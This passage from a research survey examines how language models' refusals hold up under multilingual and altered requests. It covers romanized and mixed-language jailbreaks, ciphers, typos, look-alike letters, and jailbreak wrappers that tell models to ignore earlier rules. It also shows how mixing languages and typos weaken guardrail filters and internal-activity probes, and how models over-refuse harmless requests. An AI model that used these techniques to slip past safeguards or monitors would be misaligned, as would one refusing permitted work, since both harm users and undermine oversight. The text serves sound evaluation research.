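| Version of the prompts | Korean, Aya | Hindi, Llama | Yoruba, Qwen | Scottish Gaelic, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 14% | 15% | 75% | 90% |
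| Repeated translation | 51% | 48% | – | – |
| Romanization | 98% | 99% | 0% | 0% |

Romanized Korean also reached 99% on Llama, and romanized Chinese reached 97%. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that romanization weakens refusals in languages not normally written in the Latin alphabet, and that the script matters more than the amount of training text.

The near-total rates show that the models almost stopped refusing, but not that they gave harmful help. The researchers excluded incoherent responses, but their filter checked only the language, length and validity of the characters, so a fluent English response on the wrong subject would pass. This is a serious problem for romanized Chinese, because Altıntaş and colleagues found that writing simple Chinese questions in pinyin cut small models' accuracy nearly to chance. The models may therefore have misunderstood many of the romanized harmful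 prompts. Romanized Hindi is more common online, so Llama may have understood more of it, but the study did not measure comprehension.

The rates of 0% are even harder to interpret. Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic already use Latin letters, so romanizing them should do little more than remove accents and other marks. Such a small change is unlikely to make Qwen refuse every prompt when it had failed to refuse 90% of the ordinary Scottish Gaelic ones. An error in the conversion or the scoring is a more likely explanation than an improvement in safety. Even if the refusals were real, they could be over-refusal, and the main results do not include refusal rates for the harmless counterparts.

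Ifebi and colleagues also report the difference between each rate and an English baseline. For Qwen with romanized text, the difference was −38 percentage points in Yoruba, −44 in Scottish Gaelic and −48 in Russian. Because the rates in Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic were 0%, their baselines would have to be 38% and 44%, and the Russian baseline would have to be at least 48%. A single English baseline cannot produce all three differences, and the paper does not define any other baseline. These values are also far higher than one would expect for plain English requests from AdvBench. The negative differences are therefore not evidence that romanization made Qwen safer than it is in English.

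Mixing had a more even effect across languages than translation. In the lowest tier, Llama's non-refusal rate with mixed prompts was 82% for Yoruba, 85% for Zulu and 46% for Guarani. Aya's rates were 62%, 62% and 42%. Ifebi and colleagues call mixing the most broadly effective of the four changes and suggest that it disrupts how models identify a text's language.

A simpler explanation is that this kind of mixing hides the harmful part of the request. A model with poor Guarani may misinterpret the key words in an otherwise English sentence and write something harmless, which the study counts as a successful attack. Banerjee and colleagues translated only the most toxic words, graded the responses for harm, and found harmful responses at well below the rate for fully mixed questions. The two studies used different languages and prompts, but the contrast suggests that counting non-refusals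 could greatly overstate the harm from such mixing.

The paper also reports a sharp decline in safety between the second and third tiers. It classes Llama as refusing in 75% of cases in the second tier and 31% in the third, and Qwen as refusing in 88% and 50%. These percentages appear to count combinations of language and type of change, not individual prompts, since the third tier has four languages and four changes, and five of 16 combinations is 31%. A few languages crossing a threshold could therefore look like a sudden change in behavior. In the same classification, Aya complies in 95% of cases in the lowest tier, which is hard to reconcile with its average non-refusal rate of about 35% on ordinary translations there.

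The study's measurements of the models' internal activity suggest that a model can recognize harm without refusing. However, the study took these measurements on ordinary translations, so they do not test the explanations for language mixing or romanization.

### Lower success rates with romanized text

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found in *IndicJR* that romanization lowered jailbreak success. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Grok-4 and several versions of Llama, on a benchmark of 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. In most tests, the model had to state in a fixed format whether it would comply, refuse or abstain, and give a reason.

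| Form of the text | Success rate in the fixed format |
|---|---|
| Usual script | 75.5% |
| Alternating lines in the usual script and Latin letters | 48.8% |
| Latin letters | 41.6% |

"Mixed" text in this benchmark combines scripts, not languages. Romanization lowered the rate in all 12 languages, including from 80% to 37% in Urdu and from 68% to 45% in Tamil. The effect varied more between models than between languages. The rate fell by 64 percentage points for Gemma 2-9B and 9 for GPT-4o, but barely changed for Qwen 1.5-7B.

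The test with different scripts used harmless Wikipedia passages surrounded by instructions typical of jailbreaks, such as telling the model to ignore earlier rules. A "successful jailbreak" therefore means that the model agreed to carry out a harmless task. The test may measure resistance to manipulative instructions, but it cannot show whether a model recognizes a harmful request in romanized text.

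This also explains the most alarming result in the paper, a success rate of nearly 100% when models could answer freely. In that part of the benchmark, any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, even though the underlying task was harmless. The models failed to refuse 12% to 21% of openly harmful requests, but that set had only 60 prompts, five in each language.

The fixed format changed how often models refused. GPT-4o refused 65% of plain harmless requests in this format and none when it could answer freely. Llama 3.3-70B refused 92% of the plain harmless requests but complied with 98% of the harmless passages surrounded by jailbreak instructions, so neither figure reflects how harmful the requests were.

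The scoring also makes it unclear whether the lower success rates for romanized text come from more refusals, more abstentions or more broken responses. According to the paper, a response that broke the format counted as abstaining, which would lower the success rate. But the paper also reports a 96% success rate for Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages, even though only 19% of its responses had a valid format. Both figures can be right only if the calculation left out many of the invalid responses.

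Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the effect partly to fragmentation. The correlations between their measures of the text and the change in success are only about 0.3 in size, so each measure accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation.

The two benchmarks can disagree because they classify confusion differently. If romanization makes a prompt hard for a model to understand, the model may give an irrelevant reply in *Minionese*, which counts as a successful attack. In *IndicJR*, the same confusion may lead it to refuse, abstain or perhaps break the format, which counts as resistance.

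This explanation is plausible but untested. The studies also differ in their prompts and models, and they used different conversion programs even for Hindi, which both include. A direct test would send the same harmful and harmless requests to the same models in both scripts and record harm, refusal and comprehension separately.

### Detecting harmful messages

Chatbots and online platforms also use models to label messages written by people. A model that fails to recognize hate speech or a threat can cause harm without producing harmful text. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024) tested guardrails, which are separate models that check messages for harmful content. When GPT-3.5 replaced some words in English prompts with words from other languages, the guardrails detected fewer of the harmful prompts. Mixing languages can therefore weaken filters as well as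 a chatbot's own refusals.

Romanized and mixed text does not always make labels less reliable. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) examined how five models labeled hate speech in five Urdu datasets. Depending on the model and dataset, 15.9% to 31.6% of the labels changed between the Urdu text and its translation. The models missed 2.4% to 9.9% of cases in the Urdu version but not in the translation. Open-weight models did substantially worse than the leading commercial ones on both measures. The size of the differences depended partly on translation quality.

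All five models' labels were most stable for text in romanized Urdu or a mix of Urdu and English. The paper cautiously suggests that Latin letters narrow the safety gap between scripts. Stable labels can still be wrong, since a model may miss the same hateful message in every version.

*U-MIRAGE* (2026), a test of medical questions in Urdu, found that models consistently did better with romanized Urdu than with the usual script. The paper attributes this to a closer match with the text in the models' training data. Romanization may therefore make a language easier for a model to read, at least when people commonly write it that way.

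This complicates the explanation for the result in *IndicJR* that Urdu had the largest fall in success after romanization. If models read romanized Urdu well, confusion is a less likely cause. But the kind of romanization may matter. Urdu script usually leaves out short vowels, so a conversion program has to fill them in and can produce spellings people would not use. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri acknowledge that their standardized romanization may not capture the irregular spelling of real messages.

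Research on harmful language in Urdu is also scarce. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* reviewed all 205 papers from nine editions of a leading workshop on online abuse and found none devoted to Urdu, which it describes as the world's tenth most spoken language. Urdu hate speech has no standard benchmark, so developers have no common way to check whether a filter works equally well in both scripts.

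## Safety tests with misspelled, re-encoded and corrupted text

No published study appears to have tested whether models refuse harmful requests in naturally corrupted text, such as mojibake, text with replacement characters, legacy encodings or the raw output of scanning software. This is the main gap in the evidence, because scraped text contains such damage and models can read some of it.

*A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) groups misspellings, typos, scanning errors and wrong encodings because all change characters by accident. Of these, safety researchers have tested misspellings and typos. Their other tests change characters on purpose, with ciphers or substitute letters. These changes differ from natural corruption in ways that limit what the tests can show.

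### Misspelled requests

For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) collected 440 harmful requests, ten on each of 44 subjects, and rewrote each one in 20 ways. One version contained misspellings and four used ciphers, including Morse code and a cipher that replaces each character with its ASCII number in digits. Unlike mojibake, the ASCII cipher involves no misread bytes. They counted a response as fulfilling the request only if it gave substantial help, and counted everything else, including nonsense, as a refusal.

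| Model | Original | Misspelled | Lowest and highest of four ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 35% | 0–46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 16% | 0–2% |
| Llama 3-70B | 35% | 36% | 0–3% |
| Llama 3-8B | 22% | 30% | 0–2% |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | 30% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 35% | 33% | 1–5% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 69% | 0–2% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | 69% | 0–1% |

With 440 prompts, a difference of up to about six percentage points could be due to chance, so only Gemma-7B and Llama 3-8B clearly gave more help with misspelled requests. Adding technical terms had a larger effect on every model, raising the rates by 8 to 19 points. The original rates are high partly because the subjects include some that many models discuss freely, such as legal advice, so they are not comparable with rates on AdvBench.

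In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models. They averaged misspellings with five other style changes, such as slang and dialect. The average was close to the rate for the original prompts in GPT-5.5 (19.3% versus 17.0% for the originals), Claude Sonnet 5 (19.9% versus 18.2%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (23.6% versus 23.2%). The average doesn't show the effect of misspellings alone, but GPT-5.5's highest rate for any of the 20 versions was 26.1%, for slang, so misspellings raised its rate by at most about nine points.

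A small change in the overall rate can also hide many changes in individual answers. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tested several open models on harmful requests altered with realistic typos and paraphrases. Some safe responses became unsafe, and some unsafe ones became refusals. Of the published tests, this is the closest to accidental damage, but models' responses also vary when the text is undamaged. When Latif and colleagues ran one model twice with the same prompts and settings, only 55% to 63% of its responses were identical. Researchers have to subtract this ordinary variation before they can attribute changes to the typos.

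Tests that try many randomly damaged versions of a request overstate the chance that a single accidentally damaged message will get a harmful answer. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly changed a small share of the characters in each request. The largest increases in success rate were 11 to 21 percentage points across the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models. The researchers made 25 altered versions of every request and counted a success if the model complied with more than a set share of them, but they compared this with a single answer to the undamaged request. When they also sampled the undamaged request repeatedly, random damage only sometimes raised the success rate further.

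Typos can also affect safeguards other than the model's own refusals. Some developers monitor a model with probes, small classifiers that check its internal activity for signs of unsafe intent. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi found that ordinary typos barely changed a model's response but sharply changed the signal that a probe reads at the misspelled word. So a model could handle a misspelled request correctly while the probe misclassifies it.

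### Requests in cipher

Seven of the eight models that Xie and colleagues tested gave almost no help with requests in cipher. Most could not decode the requests and produced nonsense, which counted as refusal. GPT-4o, the strongest of the eight, helped more often with two of the ciphers than with the original prompts (by 12 and 16 points) and less often with the other two. These results fit mismatched generalization.

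Among the newer models, GPT-5.5 helped with 4.7% of the requests, averaged over the four ciphers, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 0.8%. Latif and colleagues ran every response through a decoder before grading it, assuming that the model would reply in the same cipher. A harmful reply in plain English would have come out as noise and counted as a refusal. They warn that low rates may reflect failed decoding, so the figures do not show that these models recognize harmful requests in cipher.

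*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) distinguished whether a model refuses to process a disguised harmful instruction from whether it avoids producing harmful text. A single success rate combines the two. The study asked five models to decode harmless passages, harmful instructions and the openings of harmful answers. The table shows how often each model recovered the exact text, averaged over four simple ciphers.

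| Model | Harmless text | Harmful instructions | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 19% | 18% |
| Mistral Large | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Maskey and colleagues treat Claude's 25-point drop on harmful instructions as over-refusal, because decoding an instruction is not the same as carrying it out. GPT-4o failed in the opposite way by decoding harmful answers almost as often as harmless text. The harm was slight because these "answers" were only short opening phrases.

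Exact recovery is also an imperfect measure of refusal. With Morse code, Claude's exact recovery fell from 95% on harmless text to 61% on harmful instructions, and a score for overlapping wording fell just as far, from 0.98 to 0.64, which is the pattern outright refusals would produce. With another cipher, exact recovery fell from 90% to 58%, but the overlap score fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so Claude must have decoded most of the text and got a few words wrong. The Gemini result is not evidence about safety, since the model could hardly decode anything.

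The study also tested separate filters with GPT-4o. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, made almost no difference when it checked the coded input. When it checked GPT-4o's output instead, recovery of harmful instructions fell from 42% to 5% and recovery of harmless text did not fall. Filtering the output may also help with corrupted requests, because a model can answer a garbled message in clean text. Another filter, which blocked statistically improbable text, cut GPT-4o's recovery of harmless text in one cipher from about 90% to 10%. Such a filter could also block damaged messages from ordinary users, whatever the request.

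### Matched harmless requests

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for over-refusal of altered text. They sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, each in plain text, in look-alike letters from other alphabets and in styled letters. The table gives refusal rates.

| Model | Plain: harmful / harmless | Look-alike: harmful / harmless | Styled: harmful / harmless |
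|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% / 10% | 99% / 99% | 59% / 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% / 11% | 91% / 30% | 86% / 9% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% / 16% | 93% / 48% | 44% / 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% / 1% | 91% / 63% | 100% / 100% |

Llama no longer distinguished harmful from harmless requests written in look-alike letters, while Qwen still did so fairly well. This difference appears only when harmless requests are tested too, because the four models seem almost equally safe when judged on the harmful ones alone. Mistral refused every request in styled letters because it could not read the letters.

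Tülu's result with styled letters is the best sign of a real safety gap among these tests. The model could read the letters perfectly and refused few harmless requests, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 95% to 44%. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals, not harmful answers, so some of the responses that weren't refusals may have been useless.

The altered requests also included instructions saying that the text was encoded. To measure the effect of those instructions, the researchers added them to unaltered requests. The instructions, rather than the look-alike letters, caused the loss of discrimination between harmful and harmless requests in two of the four models, while the letters caused it in a third. Text corrupted by accident does not come with such instructions.

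### Why deliberate changes are weak evidence

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found in *Adversarial Tokenization* that deliberately re-splitting words can weaken refusal, and other researchers report the same for deliberate respelling. Someone disguising a request keeps only changes that leave it understandable to the model. Accidental damage isn't filtered this way, so it may remove the one word that makes a request harmful, or a quantity without which the answer is useless. If all the letters in a Hindi request have become replacement characters, there is nothing left for the model to obey or refuse.

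Results from deliberate changes could overstate the risk from accidental damage. They could also understate it, because developers have a reason to train against ciphers, which are rare in ordinary messages and closely associated with attempts to evade refusals. A common form of mojibake, by contrast, may be familiar to a model from pretraining but absent from its safety data. The size of either error is unknown, so a rate measured with ciphers cannot be converted into a rate for mojibake.

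### A direct test

A test of natural corruption could use existing methods:

1. Native speakers write pairs of harmful and harmless requests, matched in subject and length. They write them in English and in languages that encoding damage affects more severely, such as Hindi, Burmese and Tajik. About 200 pairs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful responses from 2% to 8%.
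2. Each model answers the clean requests several times, along with a clean but reworded version. These controls show how much its answers vary without any damage.
3. The researchers damage both requests in a pair in the same way, using real faulty conversions and scanning software. The noise types that Kargaran and colleagues collected for their language classifier would be a starting point.
4. They repeat this at several levels of severity. For mojibake, the levels could be damage to accents and punctuation only, one misreading of the whole text, two misreadings, and a misreading that permanently loses some bytes.
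5. The model receives each damaged request without any added instructions. The researchers average the results over random examples of damage and never count only the most successful one.
6. Graders who can see the clean original record the harmful response rate, the refusal rate and the comprehension rate at each level. The comprehension rate should come mainly from the harmless requests, because a refusal may not show whether the model understood.

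Safety tests should include each type of damage in the proportion found in training corpora, but no audit has measured those proportions. Until one does, researchers could report results for each type separately and calculate a weighted average later. They would need a second set of weights for users' messages, since a fault that is common in old web pages may be rare in chat.

Tests need several levels of corruption because harmful responses may rise and then fall as damage increases. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern with images of text. Harmful answers were less common when the text was clear, most common when its quality was middling and rare when it was illegible. The requests also included jailbreak instructions, so the pattern may not hold for plain requests. By contrast, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual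 Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that accuracy on ordinary tasks falls steadily as typos increase.

The invented figures below show how to tell the main outcomes apart.

| Outcome | Harmful responses | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 2% | 96% | 4% | 98% |
| Safety gap | 15% | 78% | 4% | 92% |
| Lost comprehension | 1% | 15% | 12% | 20% |
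| Blanket refusal | 0% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Results indicate a safety gap only if harmful responses rise well above both clean controls while comprehension stays high. If comprehension collapses and most replies are irrelevant, the test shows only that the model could not read the text. A study that counted every non-refusal as a successful attack would report an 85% attack success rate for the third row, while one that used the scoring in *SORRY-Bench* would report 99% refusal. For the blanket refusal row, researchers have to measure comprehension with a separate task, such as asking the model to restate the harmless requests.

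Some results would remain ambiguous. If the rate of harmful responses stayed at 2% while comprehension fell to 50%, the rate among requests the model understood would have doubled to about 4%. In a test of 200 harmful requests, both rates would rest on only four harmful responses, too few to distinguish a small safety gap from chance.

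## Native-speaker evaluation and the difference between refusal and incomprehension

Refusals, misreadings and irrelevant text all lower a harmful response rate, but someone who reads the language can usually tell them apart.

### The rate among understood prompts

The model in the earlier example refuses 40 of 100 harmful prompts, answers 20 harmfully and misunderstands the other 40. Its harmful response rate is 20%. Among only the prompts it understood, the rate is 33% (20 out of 60) if it understood all 40 prompts it refused, 40% if it understood 30 of them, and 100% if it understood none. The rate among understood prompts is a rough forecast of the model's overall harmful response rate if it learned to understand the remaining prompts and responded to them as it does to the ones it already understands.

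The rate among understood prompts can mislead when researchers compare languages. A model with weak Yoruba probably understands mainly the simpler Yoruba prompts, so its Yoruba and English rates cover different sets of requests. Comparing only the prompts it understood in both languages would reduce this problem.

Native speakers labeled GPT-4o's responses to the same 50 prompts in Swahili and Igbo for Akinode and colleagues. They judged 46% of the responses harmful in each language. In Swahili, GPT-4o refused 48% of the prompts and gave off-target responses to 6%, while in Igbo it refused 4% and gave off-target responses to 50%. Excluding off-target responses, the harmful share was 49% in Swahili and 92% in Igbo.

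Harmless prompts provide a separate check on comprehension. *SpeechJBB* (2026), a test of nine models that accept spoken requests, paired harmful requests with similar harmless ones. When speakers switched between two languages, the models complied with 55.7% of the harmless requests, down from 70.9%, and gave off-target responses to 16.7%, up from 4.6%. Poorer comprehension alone should also have reduced harmful answers, but these rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. The models therefore seem to have become less likely to refuse the requests they understood.

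### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to score harm, helpfulness and comprehension separately. The team assembled 400 harmful prompts in English, 100 each on hate and abuse, dangerous instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes. They wrote 228 and adapted the rest from existing benchmarks to Nigerian settings. A linguist corrected a machine translation of the prompts into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated them into Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, without machine help.

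Two native speakers per language scored the responses, and a third person settled disagreements. The published rates are based on a sample of 120 responses per model and language, so a rate near 40% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Each cell in the table gives the percentages refused, harmful and understood, in that order.

| Model | English | Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
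| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 18 / 50 | 1 / 41 / 72 | 37 / 23 / 55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 13 / 98 | 55 / 6 / 92 | 67 / 12 / 98 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 38 / 16 / 74 | 0 / 31 / 31 | 36 / 31 / 68 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 21 / 34 / 82 | 0 / 11 / 8 | 8 / 46 / 50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34 / 13 / 99 | 1 / 1 / 8 | 27 / 28 / 87 |
| Aya 101 | 5 / 60 / 68 | 0 / 25 / 28 | 4 / 48 / 52 |

GPT-4o mini shows the clearest safety gap. Its refusal rate fell by 46 points from English to Yoruba and its rate of harmful answers rose by 23, although it understood most of the Yoruba prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash also understood Yoruba well but still refused more than half of the prompts, so good comprehension does not always mean weak refusals.

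The other four models mostly failed to understand Yoruba. Qwen3-32B had the lowest harmful response rate, 1%, but a comprehension rate of only 8%. Aya 101, whose training data covers 101 languages including Yoruba, had a comprehension rate of 28%. Some responses were neither refusals nor harmful in the ordinary sense. In the study's examples, Llama 3.1-8B repeated the prompt over and over, and Aya 101 repeated a Yoruba greeting.

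The paper's summary contrasts refusal rates of up to 69% in English with rates as low as 0% in Yoruba, but these figures come from different models. Gemini, which had the 69% rate, still refused 55% of the Yoruba prompts. The three models that refused no Yoruba prompts refused between 5% and 38% of the English ones.

Problems with the comprehension scores also rule out dividing harm by comprehension across the whole table. Annotators rated 11% of Llama 3.1-8B's Yoruba responses as harmful but only 8% as showing comprehension, so they must have rated some as harmful that showed no comprehension. A response that repeats a hateful prompt could be rated this way. In English, the annotators seem to have counted GPT-4o mini's refusals as failures to understand, since its refusal and comprehension rates add up to 97%. They cannot have done the same for Gemini, which had a refusal rate of 69% and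 a comprehension rate of 98%.

If all of GPT-4o mini's English refusals showed understanding, then about 19% of its responses to the prompts it understood were harmful in English, compared with 57% in Yoruba. The scoring would then explain why its measured comprehension was higher in Yoruba (72%) than in English (50%). Some helpfulness scores are also inconsistent. Refusals were supposed to score zero for helpfulness, yet the study reports that 48% of Gemini's English responses were helpful, even though at most 31% were not refusals.

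The two annotators disagreed about comprehension on only 3% of Yoruba responses and 8% of Pidgin ones, so these inconsistencies are not a sign of careless individual ratings. People can apply a rule consistently even when the rule treats refusals differently from one model to another.

In Pidgin, the weakness was concentrated in cultural stereotypes, where the harmful response rate averaged over the six models was 44%, compared with 26% in English. For dangerous instructions, the average refusal rate (52%) and harmful response rate (27%) were the same in both languages. The rubric for stereotypes covered overly positive generalizations as well as negative ones, so a harmful response in that category is not necessarily as severe as one involving dangerous instructions.

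### Confused responses from Tiny Aya

A volunteer team in the Cohere Labs community found the same ambiguity with mixed-language prompts. They tested Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model from Cohere, with harmful prompts that combined English with Hindi or Romanian. Some responses were incoherent or in the wrong language, and others treated the prompt as a text to translate. The team gave their judge model a third label, "confused", for such responses.

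The model refused 66% of the prompts and gave confused responses to about 30%. A benchmark with only two labels, safe and unsafe, would count both as safe and report 96% safety. The remaining 4% of responses were harmful. If the model understood every prompt, that rate could be from 4% to 34%, depending on how it handled the prompts that now confuse it. Native and near-native speakers checked the prompts, but the team does not report how well the judge's "confused" labels matched human ones.

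Benchmarks score incoherent responses differently, so the same response can raise a model's safety score on one and lower it on another. SORRY-Bench, by Xie and colleagues, counts nonsense as a refusal. AfriGuard (2026), a benchmark for African languages, gives a low safety rating to any response that avoids harm only because it is incoherent or off topic.

### The safety institutes' joint exercise

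Government institutes met the same difficulty when they jointly tested models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) introduced the exercise, which Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed results. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2-27B in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks.

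Annotators at the institutes judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of responses were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other; the report does not name the models. The acceptable share in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the share in English.

Some responses fitted neither label. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was a certain person's biological father, one model switched between Telugu and English and ended by giving the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon. The question was a test of privacy. The response disclosed nothing private about the man, but it was not a refusal. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise to cover unusual cases, and recommend more specific labels for hallucinations, off-topic text, gibberish and mixed languages.

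Refusals can also be hard to recognize. French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi responses tended to avoid a blunt "no", which would seem impolite. Some Cantonese responses offered a lawful alternative without explicitly refusing. A program that searches for stock refusal phrases would probably miss many of these. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) used such a program to measure GPT-4o's refusals in Kazakh and acknowledges that the program may count polite or idiomatic refusals as compliance. The reported 28.2% refusal rate could therefore be too low.

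The institutes' judge model disagreed with the human annotators most often in Japanese (18.9% of responses) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, including Swahili, it disagreed on 5% or less. The amount of text available in a language therefore did not predict the judge's reliability. Its most common error was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content.

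These figures give only a rough ranking of the languages. Some languages were tested on only part of the prompt set, and the Cantonese test left out the jailbreak prompts, which caused the most disagreement outside English. Most languages had few annotators. The annotators also wrote down why they disagreed with the judge, so they may have seen its labels before choosing their own, which would have inflated agreement.

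### Agreement between judge models and people

Akinode and colleagues checked GPT-4.1 and two newer judges against the majority label of three native speakers. The table shows the percentage of responses where each judge matched that label.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Hausa | 70% | 76% | 74% |
| Chichewa | 66% | 71% | 68% |
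| Yoruba | 61% | 67% | 69% |
| Igbo | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| Amharic | 57% | 63% | 60% |

The newer judges were slightly better on average, but each agreed with the speakers on less than two-thirds of the Amharic responses. The speakers labeled 26% of GPT-5.2's responses harmful. For the same model and languages, GPT-4.1 labeled an average of at most 13% harmful on each of the benchmark's sets of directly worded prompts. The 50 prompts that the speakers saw may have been unusually difficult, but a difference this large suggests that GPT-4.1 missed many harmful answers. Its low rates for recent models in African languages may therefore underestimate the harm.

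Percent agreement can make a judge look better than it is when one label is much more common than the others. Many studies instead report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, GPT-4o's kappa with human annotators was 0.69 in Hindi, 0.67 in Bengali and 0.65 in Marathi. These values are fairly good, but all three languages have far more text online than Igbo or Chichewa.

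Human graders also disagree with each other. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), two people graded 300 responses from a Bengali test. Their kappa was 0.59 when they chose between safe and unsafe, but only 0.29 when they chose among four grades. The judge, a Claude model, had a kappa of 0.67 with one person and 0.56 with the other, so it agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. A single person's labels would therefore have been a poor standard for measuring the judge's errors.

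Some checks on a judge do not actually test it in the language concerned. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* found that the better judge was much less accurate in Swahili than in Korean, but GPT-5 had translated all the responses into Korean for the human annotators, so translation errors could explain part of the difference.

Translation can also change a judge's verdict. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labeled 49% of 75 Lao responses harmful, but 59% of the same responses after machine translation into English. For Haitian Creole, the share rose only from 49% to 51%. Without human labels, we cannot know which Lao figure is more accurate.

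Using several judge models is not a substitute for native speakers. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that agreement among judge models, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 0.66 in Javanese to 0.80 in Korean. But judges trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. The evaluators that Nguyen and colleagues compared also did not differ consistently in strictness. The trained classifier counted far more successes than the Qwen3 judge in low-resource languages, but it counted none for one English jailbreak that Qwen3 scored at 37%.

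Researchers often fail to validate judge models in the languages that need it most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Eight did not check the judge directly, including three that judged text in low-resource languages. Only four papers dealt with safety or toxicity, so the survey mainly describes general practice in language research.

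### Medical questions and over-refusal

In medicine, a model's failure to understand can itself cause harm. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa. Two fluent Hausa speakers graded all 128 responses. They agreed on whether a response was harmful in 82.8% of cases, but they would have agreed about 78% of the time by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22.

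Nearly all the disagreements concerned unintelligible or evasive Hausa responses to emergencies. One rater considered such a response harmful because the patient would not learn to seek urgent care, while the other looked only for harmful content. Oladimeji and colleagues then ruled that failing to give urgent advice in an emergency was harmful, but unintelligible text in other cases was not. This definition, which the raters had not agreed on beforehand, lowered the harmful share in Hausa from 38% to 25% for the five smaller models.

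Explicit refusals of medical questions are rare in the leading commercial models. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, counted a response as a refusal only if the model declined and gave no useful information. The table shows the percentage of each model's 400 responses in each language that were refusals.

| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | o4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
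| English, German, Spanish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Portuguese, Japanese | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thai | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Swahili | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zulu | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o's rate in Zulu corresponds to eight refusals. Across the wider range of models, poor answers were a much larger problem than refusals, even in Zulu. The judge gave an overall score below 3 out of 5 to 10% of ten models' responses in English, 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. Medical experts checked the judge only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. In Japanese, only 64% of its scores were within one point of the experts' scores, and it gave lower scores than they did. The exact figures for Swahili and Zulu are therefore uncertain.

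Models refuse harmless prompts more often when the prompts resemble harmful ones, but this over-refusal is not consistently higher in smaller languages. Before the training experiments by Neuwinger and colleagues, an Olmo model refused 48% of such prompts in Czech and 7% in Amharic, while a Llama model refused 11% in Czech and 25% in Amharic.

A low refusal rate for harmless prompts can be a sign of poor comprehension. On the harmless prompts in Akinode and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o refused 45% in English and only 26% in Amharic. But it helped with fewer of the Amharic prompts (35%, compared with 42% in English), because more of its responses were off-target (39%, compared with 13%).

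### What to report for each language

A comparison between languages needs to include at least the percentages of all harmful prompts that the model refused, answered harmfully and failed to engage with, so that readers can calculate other rates. It also needs to include the rates of helpful answers, refusals and off-target responses on matched harmless prompts.

The study should state how it counted refusals when scoring comprehension, and how raters handled repeated prompts, partial answers, and warnings followed by harmful content. It should also describe who wrote or corrected the translations, since Marx and Dunaiski found that harmful responses were more common where translations were better. In *HealMed*, expert corrections to machine-translated questions changed accuracy in Zulu by an average of 5.8 points, up or down, although the experts changed only about 1% of the words.

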